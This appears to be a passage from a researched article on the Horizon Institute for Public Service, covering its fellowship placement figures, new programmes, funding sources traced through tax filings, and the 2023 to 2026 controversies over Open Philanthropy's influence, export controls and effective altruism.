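Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that fellowships are "not a long-term solution by themselves" because government needs this expertise permanently and in-house, and the programmes are too small to meet the demand. By that standard, the number of fellows who become permanent government staff matters most.

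### Growth, placement and retention

Horizon has grown quickly. Its 2025 class had 27 fellows, almost twice as many as the first, and the organisation ended that year with 18 full-time staff, up from 11 employees in 2023. In a January 2026 job advertisement, Horizon reported that more than 80 fellows had received placements since 2022. It also said the fellowship had helped more than 100 experts into important roles, a total that probably includes some of the 35 people due to start in 2026. A larger figure, more than 150 career moves, covers all of Horizon's programmes, so it is not a count of fellows.

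The 100% placement rate is Horizon's own figure. By July 2026 Horizon was describing it as "nearly 100%", so at least one person may have failed to match. The rate also depends on whom Horizon counts. Under the 2021 rules, finalists on the think tank and executive branch tracks had two months after training to find a host, and left the programme if they found none. Finalists officially became fellows only once they had a host, which would make a 100% placement rate for "fellows" true by definition. A rate based on everyone who starts training is more informative, and Horizon's latest wording seems to describe one.

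Horizon also reports that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government. Founders Pledge gave a retention rate of 100% when Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows. It interviewed several fellows and several people who work in policy, but does not describe tracking alumni itself, so its figure probably came from Horizon too. Both rates count policy jobs outside government, so they could be high even if most alumni worked at think tanks and government gained little of the permanent expertise Zwetsloot wants it to have.

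The closest thing to evidence of Horizon's own effect comes from Founders Pledge's interviews with fellows. All of them felt that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service, and all planned to continue. But Founders Pledge interviewed only a few fellows, and people who got a job through a programme may give it too much credit.

None of these figures shows what would have happened without Horizon. It accepts a small fraction of its applicants, many of whom would do well anyway, and several members of the first class already had policy careers. Suppose 60 of every 100 finalists whom Horizon narrowly rejected found policy jobs. A 90% retention rate would then mean Horizon had changed the careers of roughly 30 fellows in 100. Comparing fellows with those finalists would give a much better estimate, though it would still not account for the person a host might have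 hired instead of a fellow.

Founders Pledge nevertheless called Horizon one of the best bets for supporting new talent in the field. It argued that Horizon could use more money to expand without necessarily displacing other funders. This argument is reasonable for donors who already accept Horizon's model, but it doesn't measure Horizon's impact.

### New programmes in 2025 and 2026

Fellowships reach few people, so in 2023 Zwetsloot was looking for ways to help more. That year Horizon launched its career website, ran a biosecurity careers weekend with Brown University, and held a webinar series with Texas A&M University and the nonprofit SeedAI. By January 2026 Horizon counted more than 150,000 users of the website and had supported over 1,000 people through events, advising and headhunting. It linked this support to "many dozens" of job changes.

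The largest addition is the Career Accelerator, which Horizon launched in April 2025. It offers mentoring, training and introductions to hiring managers, and participants can use it to pursue a full-time job, a part-time role, an internship or graduate school. The first two cohorts had more than 60 participants in total, and Horizon committed about $400,000 in career grants. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*, another advertisement from early 2026, mentions 15 approved grants. If these are the same grants, the average was about $27,000, far below the $100,000 maximum. Horizon planned to expand to between 100 and 150 participants and more than $1 million in grants a year. The accelerator costs much less per person than a fellowship, but Horizon will find it harder to tell whether it made a difference, since many participants will also be applying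 for jobs on their own.

Horizon also launched the AI Policy Leadership Network, started a programme in Texas and worked more closely with the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-of-centre think tank that hosts Horizon fellows. In August 2026, Horizon and FAI ran a three-day workshop in Washington for people considering careers in AI policy, and covered their travel and accommodation. The 2025 workshop had 42 participants, according to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026). Many past participants have gone on to other Horizon and FAI programmes, including FAI's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, according to a notice from Harvard University (2026).

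The partnership addresses a shortage of technology policy specialists on the right, which Zwetsloot and Chilson discussed in May. Chilson thought the right had fewer specialists because people who trust markets tend to build companies, and because the left had invested more in training people at universities and bringing them into congressional offices. Recruiting through FAI should widen the range of views among Horizon's applicants.

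In July 2026 Horizon was recruiting for the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which sends people to executive branch offices to work on AI security. Horizon argued that the newest models had made the security risks much more obvious and that the government had too few staff who understood them. The main fellowship is too slow for this, since someone who applies in August usually starts the following summer. Rapid Response fellows must be US citizens, and Horizon prefers people who have held a security clearance. It also encourages applications from people who have worked in government, because it wants fellows to be useful from their first day, whereas in 2019 Zwetsloot had been looking for a way to help people with no policy experience.

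## The dispute over funding and influence, 2023 to 2026

Horizon's funding became a public controversy in October 2023, when Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was using Horizon to pay more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the main allies of Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal's Horizon fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

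Critics quoted in the article accused Open Philanthropy and its network of a conflict of interest, of distracting Congress from the harms AI already causes, and of hiding who was behind the fellows. These charges are largely independent. For example, a donor with no stake in any AI company could still distract Congress.

### The conflict-of-interest charge

Open Philanthropy had close ties to two leading AI companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior programme officer for AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests, or draft laws that might benefit their backers.

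The financial part of this charge holds only if a fellow favours a rule that helps OpenAI or Anthropic and the company's gain reaches the people who paid the fellow. The main example was a plan by Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley to require licences for work on advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench the few companies able to cope with it. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden the richest companies and spare smaller developers. OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to require licences, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed them.

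The link back to the donors is weaker. Levine said that the OpenAI grant bought no equity and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz had a stake in Anthropic but promised to put any returns into philanthropy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) says he transferred the stake to his charity in 2025, when it was reportedly worth about $500 million, to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Personal enrichment is therefore an unlikely motive, although a more valuable Anthropic would still mean more money for the causes he supports.

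Stretton's rule also covers policy interests, which Open Philanthropy had, since it ranked the long-term effects of AI among its top priorities. But the rule would exclude many organisations that might pay for a technology fellow. Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that TechCongress and AAAS fund congressional fellows too. The comparison is fair, though the three programmes are not entirely separate. Cause IQ lists a $150,000 grant from Horizon to AAAS, as well as its grant to the TechCongress Foundation.

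Zwetsloot answered that the fellowship is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon does not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Fellows and offices choose each other, but Horizon makes the introductions.

### Catastrophic risk and the choice of fellows

Raji worried that a focus on human extinction would lead lawmakers to neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the catastrophic scenarios "speculative science fiction". He also argued that Congress has so little time for technology that it may act on AI once and then move on, so time spent on one kind of risk leaves less for another. RAND's spokesman answered that analysts can and should discuss both. Venkatasubramanian is probably right about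 the trade-off, but it doesn't settle which risks deserve the time.

The charge against Horizon depends on whether it picked fellows who already had this focus. Zwetsloot said that Horizon does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and that fellows' views on those risks vary. But Bordelon found a document, last updated in August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interests in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". Open Philanthropy added that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview.

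The document does not contradict Zwetsloot. Someone can be interested in catastrophic risks and still think people exaggerate them. He was also describing Horizon's practice in October 2023, when the wording no longer appeared on its fellowship page. But a call that mentions catastrophic risk will attract more people who worry about it, even if nobody later asks what they believe. According to Siviq's copy of Horizon's 2022 tax return, the institute was already reviewing fellowship applications that year, so the wording may have affected the 2023 class as well as the first.

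The document also casts some doubt on Levine's claim that Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role" in screening, training or placing fellows. Open Philanthropy may have left individual decisions to Zwetsloot, but it at least put its name to a description of whom the programme wanted.

In November, The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked Zwetsloot whether Open Philanthropy's priorities biased the fellows against short-term needs. He said the relationship had been "really hands-off" from the beginning, and that Horizon takes no policy positions and passes none on to fellows. The Chronicle also asked whether fellows from big AI companies gave those companies undue influence. Zwetsloot replied that former employees do not necessarily support their old employers, and that some are quite critical because of what they saw there. His answer is plausible, but critics of the revolving door also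 worry about former employees who hope to return or still own shares. Zwetsloot mentioned no rule on fellows' shareholdings, which would be a more direct safeguard than choosing people with varied opinions.

### Who pays for Horizon

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy. He asked for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Some of this information was already public, as Bordelon found several placements on Horizon's website. Zwetsloot said that Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of its funding Open Philanthropy still provided.

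Horizon's tax filings are enough to answer the question for 2022, but mostly not for later years. The yearly totals below come from Siviq, and the sources of income come from a comparison with the grants Grantable lists.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end | Where the income came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11.9 million | $0.2 million | $11.7 million | Good Ventures, 99% |
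| 2023 | $4.4 million | $4.2 million | $11.9 million | Mostly unclear |
| 2024 | $13.1 million | $5.2 million | $19.9 million | Sponsors of donor-advised funds, 86% |

Good Ventures is the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. The public version of the 2022 return withholds donors' names, but the largest gift can be calculated from it. To show that it has public support, a charity must subtract whatever any single donor gave above 2% of the total. For Horizon, 2% of $11,937,990 was $238,760, and it subtracted $11,599,230. If only one donor exceeded the limit, that donor gave the sum of these two figures, $11,837,990, which exactly matches the Good Ventures grant. The remaining $100,000 matches a grant from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Horizon therefore seems to have received all its first-year income from funders tied to Open Philanthropy.

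Horizon cannot have recorded the Good Ventures grant in 2023, because the grant is more than two and a half times Horizon's entire income that year. Later accounts usually date it to 2023, probably because databases label the grant by the year in which Good Ventures' financial year closed. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* shows that this financial year ran from July 2022 to June 2023.

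The $2.9 million that Open Philanthropy provided for the first class is separate. Horizon's 2022 income could not have included it, although reporters have called it Horizon's seed funding. The Good Ventures return lists "Technology Policy Fellowship" payments made directly to individuals, including Joseph Keller and Krystal Jackson from the first class. Much of the $2.9 million therefore probably never passed through Horizon, which is consistent with Levine's account that Open Philanthropy paid the fellows until Horizon could do so itself.

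Horizon's sources of funding are much less clear from 2023. Grantable's list clearly accounts for only about $140,000 of the $3.9 million in donations Horizon received that year. The list also includes $6.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a sponsor of donor-advised funds, dated 2022. That sum is larger than Horizon's 2023 income, and the two Open Philanthropy grants already account for all of its 2022 income. The figure may combine several payments, or the database may be wrong.

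In 2024 the National Philanthropic Trust gave $7.5 million, Vanguard Charitable $3.4 million and Daffy Charitable Fund $0.3 million. All three sponsor donor-advised funds, charitable accounts from which the sponsor makes grants on a donor's advice, so the filings list the sponsor and not the donor. Nearly all of this money could have come from one person or from hundreds, and the donors could be Moskovitz and Tuna or people who disagree with them.

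The gifts that can be traced to publicly named donors are too small to settle the matter. The Chronicle named the Maurice Amado Foundation and the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund as other supporters. The Amado foundation gave $10,000 in 2023 and $15,000 in 2024, and the Lonsdale fund does not appear under its own name in Grantable's list. Another donor, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, gave $75,000 in 2024.

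Zwetsloot's main assurance about donors is a written fundraising policy. He told the Chronicle that Horizon works independently of its donors and turns down money from anyone who seems to want the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes. This would rule out a chip company paying for fellows to weaken an export rule, but not a donor who has no particular bill in mind and expects technically trained staff to take catastrophic risk more seriously. The second case is closer to what critics suspected of Open Philanthropy. Outsiders also cannot check how Horizon applies the policy without knowing who the donors are.

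Horizon's savings are better evidence of its independence. At the end of 2024 it had enough to cover almost four years of spending at that year's rate, so it could keep operating for a while if it lost any single donor. Much of that money came from Good Ventures, but a foundation has less influence over a grantee after paying out a grant. Horizon could answer most of the criticism about disclosure by publishing the share of its income from each major donor, or at least from Moskovitz and Tuna.

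### Senator Cruz's letters

In July 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the National Science Foundation, the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the Transportation Department. Agencies had completed every 180-day task in President Biden's executive order on AI but had hired only 150 people into AI roles. Cruz suspected that staff on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act had done much of the work, and asked for their names, duties and written agreements by 15 July.

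The four letters name Moskovitz but not Horizon. They repeat a New York Post report that he was paying the salaries of "his fellows" at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department, and cite Bordelon's article for the claim that such fellows serve their funders. Cruz probably had Horizon's fellows in mind, at least in part, but he asked the agencies about everyone on loan to them and made no finding about Horizon.

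Cruz thought Biden's order would "preemptively chill AI innovation" through too much regulation, while Politico's critics, Raji and Venkatasubramanian, feared that Congress would fail to regulate the AI systems already in use. The three agreed only that the rules might protect established companies.

The letters give weak support for Cruz's conclusion that "large AI technology companies" were shaping policy from the inside. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin. Officials* (2024) announced the inquiry in similar terms. But the two funders in the letters, Moskovitz and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, are wealthy individuals, and Cruz offered no evidence that any company had directed their giving.

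His criticism about transparency had more support. Agencies do not have to report these assignments to the Office of Personnel Management. In 2022, the Government Accountability Office warned Congress that the personnel office lacked complete data and did not know how often agencies used the programme, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). This gap makes it hard to compare Horizon's fellows with those of other organisations, and Horizon cannot fix it. When the Washington Examiner wrote about the letters in April 2026, it reported no findings from the inquiry, and Cruz's office had not responded to its questions.

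### Fellows and chip export controls

On 6 November 2025 the Washington Examiner made a more specific charge in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The charge concerned export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China and which many effective altruists support. Horizon's own profiles described one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee as "supporting export controls". They described another fellow, at the agency that administers the controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security, as researching whether export controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks. Both received offers to stay in government.

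The Examiner also pointed to Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Senators later added it to their version of the annual defence bill. While the fellow was there, Banks's office had also worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

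Horizon replied that it does not "take or advance particular policy positions", that its fellows and donors span the ideological spectrum, and that host organisations entirely direct fellows' work. An unnamed source close to the institute told the Examiner that some fellows are sceptical of export controls and of effective altruism, and some have published essays against apocalyptic claims about AI.

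The Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. This is good evidence against a partisan bias but weaker evidence against a bias towards one cause, because chip controls and licences for AI developers both had supporters in each party. Banks, a Republican, worked with Warren, a Democrat, on chip controls, and Hawley worked with Blumenthal on licences.

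The Examiner argued that Horizon had ties to effective altruism, citing first its funding from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It also pointed out that Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programmes had both worked at CSET, and that Jason Matheny, CSET's founder, had once sat on Horizon's advisory board. It did not mention Gass's senior post at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a more direct connection that would have strengthened its evidence about people.

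### Access and influence

A fellow who works in an office has access, but to show influence, a critic would need evidence that the fellow changed a bill, a rule or an official's position. The table lists the main cases that Politico and the Examiner reported.

| Host | What the reporting establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Senators Heinrich and Rounds | Their AI fellows attended a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023 | Whether either fellow affected a bill |
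| Senator Blumenthal | He hosted a fellow from OpenAI and proposed licences for advanced AI | Whether the fellow worked on the plan; his office would not say |
| Senate Commerce Committee | Its fellow worked mainly on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, then got a permanent job | Which decisions the fellow affected |
| House Foreign Affairs Committee | Its fellow did work "supporting export controls" | Which measures, and with what effect |
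| Bureau of Industry and Security | Its fellow researched export controls | Whether the research affected a rule |
| Senator Banks | He hosted a fellow and introduced the GAIN AI Act | Whether the fellow had any part in it |

The two fellows who worked on export controls come closest to showing influence, because they worked on the disputed policy itself. But their hosts may already have held their views and assigned the work accordingly. National security hawks support export controls for reasons unrelated to effective altruism. Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator decides policy and his fellow always works under senior staff, and other offices gave similar answers. The offices would be expected to say this whether or not it was true, but it also describes how congressional offices normally work.

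The Examiner's April 2026 report on CSET had stronger evidence, because it established a named person's role in a particular policy. Government documents showed that Matheny, then in the Biden White House, brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to help craft AI policy, and the news site Semafor had called Buchanan a key architect of the limits on chip exports. The Examiner cautioned that ties to CSET do not mean its donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan said he had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. Neither he nor Jeff Alstott of RAND was a Horizon fellow. Alstott told colleagues in the field in 2023 that he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers. Both cases concern organisations that Open Philanthropy funded, so they are evidence about its wider network but only weak evidence about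 Horizon.

The lack of proof is only weakly reassuring, because congressional staff rarely discuss who drafted what. Fellows may also matter more than their junior rank suggests. Zwetsloot told Politico that permanent experts would also help offices stand up to corporate lobbyists. But Irwin (2026) reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign…* that House members appeared to employ nobody who worked only on AI until Representative Nathaniel Moran began recruiting his own fellow that October. A Horizon fellow's advice has little competition in an office with no other specialist, so the shortage of experts that justifies the fellowship is also a good reason to care who pays for it.

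### The administration's attacks on effective altruism

By late 2025, people close to President Trump were criticising effective altruism as a whole. Days after the Examiner's report, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by Moskovitz and others, according to Fortune (2025). In September 2026 the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the movement of trying to strong-arm the military, and Under Secretary Emil Michael called its ideology "dangerous".

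In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) connect these attacks to the administration's campaign against AI regulation. None of the remarks they quote names Horizon, Zwetsloot or Gass. The campaign doesn't seem to have persuaded the public. A Politico poll found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The concern that Venkatasubramanian dismissed as science fiction in 2023 is now a majority view.

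The hostility could still hurt Horizon, which depends on officials being willing to host its fellows. But it had not stopped Horizon from seeking contact with the administration. For its August 2026 workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, Horizon promised participants meetings with senior AI policy practitioners in the administration, nine months after Sacks's remarks and a few weeks before Hegseth's department posted its slogan.
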